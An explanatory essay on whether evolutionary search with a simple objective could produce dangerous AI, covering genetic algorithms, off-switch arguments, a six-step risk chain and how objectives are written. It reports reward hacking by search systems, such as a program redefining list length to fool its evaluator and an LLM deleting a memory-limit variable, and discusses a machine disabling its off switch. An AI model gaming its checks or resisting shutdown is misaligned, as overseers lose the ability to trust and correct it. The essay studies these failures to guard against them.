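# Could Evolutionary Search with a Simple Objective Produce Dangerous AI? The Argument and the Evidence from Industrial Safety

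## The argument and the chain of steps it needs

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods modelled on natural selection. The program repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions, scores each one and keeps the better ones. Engineers use it to lay out circuits, schedule factory work and design parts of robots. Some people worry that an evolutionary search with a simple objective and enough computing power could produce a system that does serious harm before anybody stops it.

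A company that makes water pumps might use an evolutionary search to find a control program that raises its plant's daily output. A simulator runs each candidate program for a virtual month and counts the pumps produced, and the search builds the next round of candidates from the programs with high counts. The managers know that the count leaves out machine wear, waste and the effects on people working on the floor. They plan to watch for trouble and, if they see any, to stop the search or remove the program from the plant. That plan is their off switch, which here means any way people plan to stop a search, or a system it produced, once they see trouble. The worry is that the search finds a program that raises the count in a way nobody intended, that this program can do real damage, and that the managers act too late.

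### How the search runs

The classic form of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland first described in the 1960s. It codes each candidate as a string, usually of 0s and 1s. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes the simplest version. The algorithm starts with a random population of strings and scores each one with the fitness function, the rule that turns a candidate into a number. It then draws two parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. It cuts both at the same random point and swaps the tails (crossover), then flips each bit of the two offspring with some small probability, such as 0.001 (mutation). The offspring go into a new population, and the algorithm keeps drawing parents until that population is as large as the old one. The new population then replaces the old one and is scored in turn. A run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations,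 sometimes more.

*Simple Genetic Algorithm*, an online demonstration from Modeling Commons, uses the deliberately easy task of finding the string that is all 1s. Each string's score is the number of 1s it contains. With six-bit strings and a population of four, one round might go like this.

| First generation | Score | Second generation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010010 | 2 | 110011 | 4 |
| 110100 | 3 | 001100 | 2 |
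| 001011 | 3 | 111010 | 4 |
| 100000 | 1 | 010100 | 2 |

The draw picks 110100 and 001011 as parents. Crossing them after the third bit gives 110011 and 001100. The draw then picks 110100 again, with 010010. Crossing these after the second bit gives 110010 and 010100, and a chance mutation turns 110010 into 111010. The string 100000 leaves no offspring. The average score has risen from 2.25 to 3. In the next round, crossing 111010 and 110011 after the third bit can give 111011, one mutation short of the answer. Throughout, the program uses only the scores, not the fact that the answer is 111111.

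Strings can also encode behaviour. In one of Mitchell's examples, 200 bits encode 100 moves of a robot, and the score depends on how close the robot ends up to the exit. In the pump plant, the strings would encode control programs, and the simulator would be the evaluator, which computes the fitness function in practice. The company's objective is a plant that runs well and makes money, but the search uses only the pump count.

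Recent systems keep this loop but replace random bit-flipping with a language model that rewrites code. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) defines such a system as a task with an executable evaluator, a population of programs, one or more language models that propose changes, and a procedure that selects which programs are used to produce later generations. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) put a persistent language-model agent in charge of each subpopulation. Between evaluations, the agent designs and runs experiments on the candidate program. On two design tasks, the set-up produced better programs with these experiments than without them.

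### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent instead. A network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training software calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. This requires derivatives, whereas evolutionary search needs only scores, so it can work on programs or simulators that have no useful derivatives.

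Reinforcement learning is a kind of problem in which a system acts, receives rewards, and has to learn which actions bring more of them. Developers usually approach it with gradients, but they can also use evolution. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms*, explain that evolution judges a system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) as a whole after the system has finished, whereas the alternative they recommend learns after every action. If the pump controller opens the wrong valve on the third day, a method that learns step by step can attribute the loss to that valve, while an evolutionary search uses only the poor total for the month. This wastes experience, which matters because even their small game, with 250 states and four actions, allows 4^250 policies, or about 10^150. They add that evolutionary methods sometimes find creative solutions that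 other methods miss.

The difference has narrowed. Reinforcement learning remains the dominant way to fine-tune large language models, but Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of models with billions of parameters by evolution. They used evolution strategies, a variant that adds random noise to the weights, scores each noisy copy, and moves the original towards the noise that scored well. With weights M, noise patterns E₁ to E_N, scores f₁ to f_N and a step size α, the update is:

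M ← M + α · (1/N) · Σ Eᵢfᵢ

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, ran an evolution strategy with populations of up to 1,048,576 and matched a standard reinforcement-learning method on reasoning tasks. They also proved that in very large models, with small enough noise, the update converges to the gradient. An evolution strategy on a large network can therefore behave much like gradient descent carried out by sampling, but a search over strings or programs has no such equivalence.

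### Kaufman's complaint

Jeff Kaufman spent most of July 2017 looking into the risk from AI that is smarter than people. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), he wrote that he had never come across an example where he could see how it could happen. He said the ones he had collected "seem kind of silly". They included Nick Bostrom's machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories, another that converts all available resources into computers for calculating digits of pi, and a cancer drug with a hidden timer that kills its users before they are old enough to get cancer. He wrote that all of them leave an obvious opening for "but why wouldn't you just ...", and critics then lose interest. Nuclear war and bioterrorism don't have this problem, because anyone can picture how they would happen.

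He was criticizing the examples. In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (September 2017), he ended up undecided about whether the risk itself deserved high priority.

The argument about the pump plant can be challenged at the same points. A critic could say that the company could subtract points for wear and waste, try the program on one production line, have an engineer read it, or, above all, switch it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), calls this last reply perhaps the most common one among AI researchers. Long before, Alan Turing imagined people turning off the power "at strategic moments" and drew little comfort from it.

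Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would foresee the switch and disable it, because it would fail at its objective if switched off. This assumes that the machine is a very capable planner. It also relies on a general claim, disputed by philosophers, that agents with almost any goal would seek power and self-preservation as means to it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of this claim do not establish the strong version that the case for existential risk requires.

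Another familiar rejoinder concerns human failure. Industrial history contains many safeguards that existed but did not save anyone. Russell makes this point when Steven Pinker appeals to the "culture of safety" in advanced societies, replying that this culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. His reply does not depend on the machine being clever. Tim Urban's story about a handwriting robot, in Kaufman's collection, is built around the same idea. The company in the story has a rule against connecting such systems to the internet, but breaks it for an hour under pressure from competitors, reasoning that it can always disconnect the robot afterwards. It does disconnect the robot, but everyone dies a month later.

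### The six links

Each "why wouldn't you just" question is about stopping the story at a particular step, so it helps to list the steps. Risk analysts do this too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm, including human error and the success or failure of safeguards. For evolutionary search with a simple objective, the chain has six steps.

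1. People write the objective loosely. The company scores a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it wants. Pumps per month is easy to count; a well-run plant is not.
2. Selection finds the gap. Some candidate gets a high score by a means that does not achieve the objective, which researchers call reward hacking, and the search keeps it. A loose objective does no damage if every high-scoring program happens to be a decent one.
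3. The search yields something capable enough to do serious harm. A program that merely fools the simulator's pump counter wastes the company's money. One that overrides pressure limits in a real plant can kill people, and the larger fears about AI need far more capability than that.
4. The harmful behaviour persists outside the search. If the trick depends on a rounding error in the simulator, it stops working on real machinery.
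5. The off switch fails, or people use it too late. The switch may not work, it may stop one copy of a program that is running elsewhere, or the damage may be done before anyone reaches for it.
6. The organisation does not catch the problem. Testers, auditors and worried operators all get chances to notice, some of them long before the program leaves the simulator.

A penalty for wear and waste is meant to break link 1. A trial on a single production line limits the damage at link 3 and gives people a chance to notice the problem (link 6). Chernobyl and Fukushima bear on links 5 and 6, but they provide no evidence about links 2 to 4, which concern whether an evolutionary search can produce a capable system with harmful behaviour.

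### Putting numbers on the chain

For harm to come by this route, all six links have to hold. The chance of that is a product in which each factor takes the earlier links as given:

P(harm) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Six factors of 90% multiply to 53%, six of 50% to under 2%, and six of 10% to one in a million.

The word "given" matters because one failure can make another more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one company in ten is careless. At a careless company, the switch fails or comes too late 80% of the time, and the organisation misses the problem 80% of the time. At a careful company, each figure is 5%. Averaged over all companies, each failure has a probability of 12.5%, so an analyst who treated them as independent would multiply 12.5% by 12.5% and get 1.6%. The true probability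 of both is 6.6%, about four times as high. If the switch fails, the company is probably a careless one, so the chance that it also missed the problem rises from 12.5% to 53%.

The error can also overstate the risk. Suppose that one search in ten yields a system capable of serious harm. Suppose also that these systems attract outside testers, so organisations miss only 10% of the problems in them, compared with 50% in ordinary systems. The average miss rate is 46%, and multiplying it by 10% gives a 4.6% chance that a search yields a dangerous system whose problem is missed. The correct figure is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

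*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of some existing risk models, which treat their variables as independent or nearly so and miss how later stages depend on earlier ones. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which covers AI trained by any method, accounts for this dependence explicitly. It gives six premises conditional probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate above 10%, and using low and high values in the same chain gave results from roughly 1% to 40%.

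Some people distrust estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Their favourite example is a forecast from August 2015, described on the Alignment Forum page *multiple stage fallacy*. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put the nomination at 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, concluded that nobody should reason like this. He also warned that people gravitate towards middling guesses, so a sceptic can shrink any probability by listing more stages. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate for cryonics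 as a bad example. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), saying that he had conditioned each step on the ones before it and that spelling out the steps guards against wishful planning.

Both men accept that a chain is misleading if some of its links are optional. For example, if the pump company scores its candidates on the real plant, harm can happen during the search, so link 4 is unnecessary. Adding up alternative routes can also mislead, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. If someone carelessly assigns 5% to each of ten mutually exclusive routes, the total is 50%, when a more accurate 1% each would give 10%.

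The product also covers only one search. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk from how often something sets the chain off, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. If each search has a one in a thousand chance of disaster, a thousand independent searches have a 63% chance of at least one.

Some hazards are hard to model as a chain of steps, even when the analyst carefully conditions each step's probability on the earlier steps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) contrasts step-by-step models with a method for finding dangers that arise from small variations in everyday practice, without any single control failing outright. Link 6 is the most likely to involve this kind of hazard. If a company cuts back its reviews a little each quarter, they fail gradually,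 and the analyst has to represent several years of change with a single probability.

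## How people write objectives for evolutionary search

An evolutionary search selects candidates by their scores, so the people running it have to turn an aim such as "a light, strong bracket" into something a computer can calculate for thousands of candidates. There are several standard ways to do this, which differ mainly in how they handle conflicting aims and how much they leave for a person to decide after the search.

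### Single scores and weighted sums

The simplest fitness function is one measurement of the candidate x:

score = f(x)

When a lower value is better, the engineer puts a minus sign in front of it, as in score = −mass. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, from the user documentation for the evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve, asks for a score that rises whenever the solution genuinely improves. That is harder than it sounds. If an engineer scores a bracket on −mass alone, for example, the score is highest when the mass is zero, which means there is no bracket.

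Engineers with several aims often add them up, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁A − w₂L − w₃M

A might be a program's accuracy, L its response time and M its memory use. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns that a quantity with no upper limit will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1. It suggests dividing each quantity by its value for the starting program, so that they all begin at 1.

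Rescaling doesn't settle the weights, though. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied evolutionary coding systems to ten problems in computer systems research. One was to reorder a database table so that a language model working through it row by row could reuse more of its earlier computation. Their score was:

0.95 × (share of text reused) + 0.05 × 1/(1 + runtime)

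With these weights, cutting the runtime from two seconds to one counts for about as much as raising the share of reused text by 0.9 percentage points. Someone had to decide that this trade-off was sensible. In another task, spreading work across processors, the team gave balance and speed equal weight, and they say they struggled with the choice.

A small weight can also break ties. For a program that plays matches, Google Cloud suggests:

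score = matches won + w × (points scored ÷ points possible)

If the objective counted only wins, many weak programs would tie at zero, so it also counts points to let the search rank them. The weight w has to stay below 1. If w were 3, a program could gain more by raising its share of the points from 20% to 60% than by winning another match.

### Penalties for broken rules

Some requirements are limits. A bracket that holds most of its load is no use, however light it is. One common approach subtracts a penalty:

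score = f(x) − λ·v(x)

Here v(x) measures how badly the candidate breaks the rule and is zero if it complies, and λ is the penalty weight. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network of 50 points that should have as many links as possible but no triangles or four-link loops. The score counts the links and subtracts a penalty for each triangle or four-link loop.

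Suppose a designer wants the lightest bracket that will hold 100 kg, and uses this formula:

score = −(mass in grams) − λ × (kilograms short of 100)

The table gives the scores of five invented designs at four penalty weights, with the winner in bold.

| Design | Mass | Holds | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bracket | 0 g | 0 kg | **−100** | −200 | −400 | −600 |
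| Thin strip | 60 g | 40 kg | −120 | **−180** | −300 | −420 |
| Folded plate | 160 g | 80 kg | −180 | −200 | **−240** | −280 |
| Ribbed plate | 260 g | 100 kg | −260 | −260 | −260 | **−260** |
| Solid block | 500 g | 220 kg | −500 | −500 | −500 | −500 |

The winner changes when λ passes 1.5, 2.5 and 5. The penalty weight λ sets how many grams of metal each missing kilogram of strength counts as, and below 5 the best-scoring bracket breaks the strength rule. At λ = 4 the search selects a bracket that fails at 80 kg, and a designer who looked only at the scores would see nothing wrong.

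Raising λ fixes that fault but not those the formula leaves out. If the simulator only tests brackets with the weight hanging straight down, no value of λ will make the search favour a bracket that survives a sideways knock.

The alternative is a gate, which gives every candidate that fails a check the same failing score. Google Cloud recommends this for correctness and calls it the primary defence against programs that game the metric. Cheng and colleagues instead advise giving invalid programs a reduced score rather than zero, because a failed program may contain a good idea. In one of their runs, a program timed out after 600 seconds, but a repaired version took 2.6 seconds and was the best of the run.

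The brackets support both pieces of advice. A gate fails the thin strip and the folded plate equally, which gives the search no information that the folded plate is closer to the goal. But with a weak penalty, the folded plate wins despite failing the gate. A team can use penalties during the search and a gate before accepting the winner, although the gate will only enforce rules that somebody has thought of.

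### Pareto selection, novelty and human judgement

Pareto selection puts off the choice of weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one:

fᵢ(a) ≥ fᵢ(b) for every i, and fⱼ(a) > fⱼ(b) for some j

The search keeps every candidate that no other candidate dominates. If the objectives are low weight and high strength, all five entries in the table survive, because each heavier one holds more. The search would discard a 300-gram bracket that held 90 kg, because the ribbed plate is both lighter and stronger.

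Pareto selection would keep a 215-gram bracket that held 88 kg. That bracket could never win under the penalty formula, because it beats the ribbed plate only if λ is below 3.75 and the folded plate only if λ is above about 6.9. With Pareto selection, the designer can see it and ask whether the bracket really needs to hold the full 100 kg. The method works badly with many aims. Google Cloud advises using three to five scores, because with more than that, almost no program dominates any other and the search has little to guide it.

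Some searches reward candidates for being different. Novelty search scores a candidate by its average distance from the k most similar candidates found so far:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ d(x, nᵢ)

The n's are those nearest neighbours, and d measures how differently two candidates behave. Searching for new behaviour helps when the direct route is a dead end. A robot scored on how close it finishes to an exit can get stuck behind a wall next to the exit, while a search for new behaviour keeps trying other paths.

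A search that rewards only novelty doesn't favor good candidates, so many systems combine novelty with fitness. MAP-Elites, for example, sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. For brackets, each cell might be a combination of material and number of screws. *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark for search methods in geometry, uses MAP-Elites with OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve. A language model edits four functions, while the evaluator and the compute limits stay fixed.

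Human judgement is the remaining option, for aims such as comfort or appearance that nobody can write as a formula. A person can score every candidate in a small search but not in one that produces tens of thousands, and AlphaEvolve requires automatic scoring. Google Cloud's workaround is to show an expert pairs of results, record which one the expert prefers, and fit a logistic model to the choices:

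P(expert prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

The fitted s(x) then serves as the fitness function. It is a proxy for the expert's taste, based on the designs the expert saw. Candidates late in a search may look nothing like those designs.

### What an AlphaEvolve user supplies

AlphaEvolve comes from Google DeepMind, has produced new results in mathematics, and is now generally available on Google Cloud. Language models propose its changes. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list the three things a user provides:

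- a problem statement in ordinary language, which goes into the prompt;
- an initial program, typically a naive solution;
- an evaluation function, which scores every candidate.

For the bracket, the statement would describe the wall and the load, the initial program might output a plain slab, and the evaluation function would calculate each design's mass and simulated strength.

AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. It rewrites only the code between two markers in the program, and customers run the evaluator on machines they choose and send back the scores. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi explains in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) that the surrounding code stays fixed because changing it would change the meaning of the experiment, whereas changing the editable block changes the search strategy. In a second project, *Evolving Ranking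 Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), Bérczi let the system edit a single function that takes a fixed list of numbers and returns a rank.

The evaluator still has to handle whatever the candidate returns. One user Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed found that AlphaEvolve had defined a new type of list and redefined its length. If an unmodified evaluation function checks the length of such a list, the candidate's own code computes the result.

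Users often have help with the evaluation function too. The search can't change this function, but a second AI system may have written it. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built, a language-model assistant drafts all three items from a short description, and the user corrects them. One mathematician complained that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code".

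Writing a good evaluator takes some skill. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, usually needed at most a few hours to set one up. For most of the problems, they had the system evolve search procedures. Each procedure ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. In a problem about cylinders that all have to touch one another, they based the score on the distances between cylinders rather than on the number that touched. This gave credit for near misses and worked faster. They also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which, for example, some evaluators checked only selected points to see whether a function was positive, and the system exploited the gaps.

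### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

The study by Bäuerle and colleagues, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed account of how people revise such objectives. The team, all at Google DeepMind, spent nine months developing the interface with in-house experts. It then gave access to 11 outside mathematicians, all faculty or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, some of whom rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, each worked on problems of their own choice and could ask the developers questions in a shared channel. Over three months they created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. The team logged the set-ups and results, interviewed the participants after three or four weeks, and analysed the transcripts and messages for recurring themes.

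Few participants tried to get the objective right at the start. Most typed a brief description, looked at what the assistant produced from it, and ran a cheap local test before paying for a full search. They then launched an exploratory run, watched it, stopped it and started a modified version. The log of one representative participant shows several short runs on a single problem, followed by runs lasting several days.

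In one exchange in the shared channel, a user revised an objective for slicing a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a many-dimensional space) as possible. The search had stalled because solutions that came close earned no credit. The user asked about partial scores, where 5.1 would mean a solution used six cuts but nearly managed with five. A developer suggested crediting five cuts that covered almost everything, but the user objected that in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". They settled on a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. As in the bracket problem, if the penalty is too low, the winning set of cuts misses an edge. Users also added second scores as a cross-check, such as the best result with no violations.

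Reward hacking was a frequent failure. Participants said closing loopholes took a lot of effort, and one said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The developers had expected this and built a critique agent, a language model that checks each set-up for known patterns of reward hacking before the run. It was good at catching common patterns, which the team had seen before and described in its prompt, but new hacks still often appeared during the searches.

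People therefore had to find the rest themselves. They looked at score charts and pictures of the objects the programs had built. They rarely read the programs, which could run to more than a thousand lines. They checked often on the first day and then about once a day or less.

The study has clear limits as evidence. The people who built the tool also assessed it, they do not report what share of experiments involved reward hacking, and they acknowledge that they have little evidence for their diagnostic aids. The participants had no strict computing budget, so a failed run mattered little. Errors are also less serious in mathematics than in most fields, because a wrong construction injures nobody and a computer can often detect it. A company that pays for each run and is short of time might well revise its objectives less.

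### Advice on evaluators from systems research

Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley wrote their December 2025 guidance after running three open-source evolutionary systems on ten problems. They conclude that solutions are only as good as the evaluator. One task was to spread the "experts", the specialised parts of a large language model, across processors so that each processor had a similar load. One program balanced the load very well by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The team then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

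They observed that reward hacking became more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. In a task about placing models on processors, the language model deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the new program caught the resulting error and kept running without the limit. In a task about copying data between cloud providers cheaply, a rewritten program cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data.

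In both cases the language model changed something that should have been fixed. Keeping the memory limit and the list of data to send outside the editable part may matter more than limiting the size of edits. Cheng and colleagues also see a drawback to limiting edits, since small edits keep each program close to its parent. They advise starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing from the file any code that doesn't need to evolve.

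Their other advice is mostly about testing. Evaluators should use varied workloads and hold some back for a final check. In a scheduling task, programs tested on only one pattern of machine availability did worse on other patterns. Evaluators can also penalise long programs, which makes programs that memorise the test cases less likely to be selected. If scores vary by chance, evaluators should run each candidate several times and take the median score.

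Giving the language model more feedback does not always improve the results. In the same scheduling task, the search cut costs by 7.7% when the model received only the overall result, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received everything. The paper attributes the smaller reduction with full feedback to overfitting.

### How many practitioners rely on trial and error

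The available surveys cover reinforcement learning, where the reward function serves a similar purpose to the fitness function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners about how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% had used trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed published work on self-driving cars. Eight publications described the design process, and in all eight, the researchers had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably.

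Trial and error might still end in a good objective. Booth and colleagues tested this by watching 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, work on a toy problem for up to an hour. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants wrote an objective by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. On average they tried 4.1 versions.

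In the end, 53% of participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that a creature that followed it perfectly would do the wrong thing in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, to reward partial progress. With these rewards, the best strategy was to stay by the water and drink forever. The participant had ranked the four conditions sensibly but overlooked that rewards add up over time.

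In this experiment, a simple objective of one point for every time step without hunger would have worked. It describes the task exactly, and all the available learning methods could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added rewards for intermediate steps, and these additions caused the errors.

Language models can now do the trial and error too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes several reward functions, trains a simulated robot on each, and revises them based on the results. In one round on a button-pressing task, a single model wrote eight reward functions. The robot trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while the robot trained on the worst never succeeded. Most of the functions were weighted sums, and in later rounds the models mostly adjusted the weights.

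Two of the authors then watched recordings of the trained robots. Their ratings of whether the robot had done its task agreed well with the benchmark's score when success was easy to see, as in pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78). For robots that assist patients, the correlation was only 0.36, partly because video doesn't show force. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg, and a reviewer who had only the video could easily have approved the robot.

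### Whether anyone would use a simple objective

People do begin with simple objectives, although a sceptic might say that nobody would give a powerful search one as crude as the number of pumps produced. Google Cloud tells customers to consider starting with a single objective because it is easier to understand and debug. The method also encourages simple objectives, because a search may need thousands of automatic evaluations, and Google Cloud suggests keeping each to about ten minutes. The score therefore tends to leave out anything that takes years to show up or needs a person to judge it. When a measurement takes a lot of time or resources, Google Cloud advises using a less demanding one to guide the search and the more demanding one to confirm the best results.

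The sceptic has a stronger case about what happens after the first objective is written. The mathematicians expected their first version to be wrong, and they inspected the results and changed it, often many times. A story in which a company writes a one-line objective, runs the search and never checks the results leaves out most of what competent users do.

For the first link in the chain, this means that the objective will almost certainly leave something out, but it is much less certain that a dangerous omission will survive revision. The 53% failure rate on the toy grid can't settle this, since those participants had an hour and nothing at stake beyond a ten-dollar bonus. Revision works when people can see that the results are bad, and when bad results do no harm while people learn from them. The mathematicians usually had both advantages. At the pump company, bad results do no harm as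 long as the candidates stay in the simulator, but people can see only some of the faults. If the simulator shows that a program wastes steel, the managers can add a penalty the same afternoon. But if a program wears out bearings in a way that the simulator doesn't model, every revised version of the objective will miss it too.

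## How selection exploits gaps in an objective

A flaw that the score doesn't measure, like the worn bearings, matters only if the search selects a program that has it. This can happen even if nothing in the search targets the flaw, because a program can rank first either because it is good or because its score overstates how good it is.

### Picking high scores picks large errors

Suppose that each candidate's score is its true value plus an error:

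score = value + error

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between what developers want and what the score measures the proxy gap. To see how selection affects it, let value and error vary independently, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so:

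best score ≈ 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6

Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winning score, and only about 2.3 of the 4.6 is value. The winner's value is still far above an average candidate's, though below the 3.24 that selecting on error-free scores would have given. More searching keeps helping, since with a million candidates the best score averages 6.9, half of which is value.

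This reassuring result depends on the error being normally distributed, so that very large errors almost never occur. For an error with heavy tails, the table uses a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep the standard deviation at 1. The chance of an error larger than x then shrinks like 1/x³, much more slowly than in the normal case. The heavy-tailed scores are medians because a few extreme results pull up the average.

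| Candidates | Best score, normal error | Value in it | Best score, heavy-tailed error | Value in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 15 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 67 | 0.06 |

A candidate can only score 67 if its error is enormous, and with an error that large it doesn't need to be any good. Its expected value is roughly 4 divided by its score. The company would therefore get a better program from 100 candidates than from a million, even though the winner from a million would score higher.

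Some real searches produce errors of this kind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) describes an evolution strategy that played the Atari game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing but kept awarding points. The record rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million, though the extra points did not come from playing well.

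### How a rare exploit appears and spreads

The Q\*bert bug is better described as an exploit that a candidate either has or lacks. If a fraction p of candidates has it, the chance that at least one of n candidates does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one candidate in 10,000 has an exploit, the chance that the search finds it is about 10% after 1,000 candidates and 99% after 50,000. A population of 1,000 reaches 50,000 candidates in 50 generations, which is a short run.

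The formula treats candidates as independent draws, but in a real search they descend from one another. If part of an exploit already improves the score, selection favours candidates that have it, and their descendants are more likely to reach the full exploit than the formula predicts. But the search may never find an exploit that needs several changes at once if none of them improves the score alone.

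Once one candidate has the exploit, it spreads quickly. In tournament selection, the program fills each place in the next generation by drawing s candidates at random and copying the one with the highest score. Suppose that a candidate with the exploit always beats one without. A place then goes to a candidate without it only if all s entrants lack it. If a share q of the population lacks the exploit now, a share of about q^s will lack it in the next generation, and so on. Starting from a single carrier among n candidates, the expected number without the exploit falls below one after about

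t ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

generations, which is the standard estimate of takeover time. For a population of 1,000, it gives 13 generations with tournaments of two and between five and six with tournaments of five. A population of 50,000 takes only 19 generations with tournaments of two.

The spread looks slow at first. In the population of 1,000 with tournaments of two, carriers make up 6% after six generations, 23% after eight, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. An engineer who inspected five random candidates after the sixth generation would have a 73% chance of missing the exploit, but would see it immediately by inspecting the top scorer.

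The estimate leaves out mutation and crossover, which can break the exploit in some offspring. The first carrier can also disappear by bad luck. With tournaments of two, there is roughly a one in seven chance that no tournament draws it. Many systems remove that risk by always copying the best candidate into the next generation.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Engineers could avoid all this if they had a proxy on which a higher score never meant a worse result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such proxies exist. They call the true reward and the proxy "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rank in opposite orders:

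J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ is a policy's expected total true reward, and J₂ is its expected total proxy reward. If no policy has a higher J₂ but a lower J₁ than another, switching to a policy with a higher J₂ never lowers J₁.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a set of rooms above one that is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

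The central theorem applies when the available policies include randomised ones, so that someone could adjust a policy slightly in any direction. Under that condition, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and useless ones that give every policy the same total. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Limiting the search to policies that already score close to the best doesn't help. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

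If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, some proxy exists that is safe, informative and different from the true reward. This result is more relevant to a genetic algorithm whose fixed-length strings encode policies, because the number of possible strings is finite. But it shows only that a safe proxy exists, and checking a candidate proxy requires knowing the true ranking. A safe proxy may also have to stay very close to that ranking. In a toy world with two situations and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found 12 possible rankings of the four fixed policies. In each, a proxy could safely treat only one particular pair of policies as equal.

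The definition is strict, as they acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only misranked policy is one that nobody would ever find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change, so a hackable proxy may never lead to any hacking.

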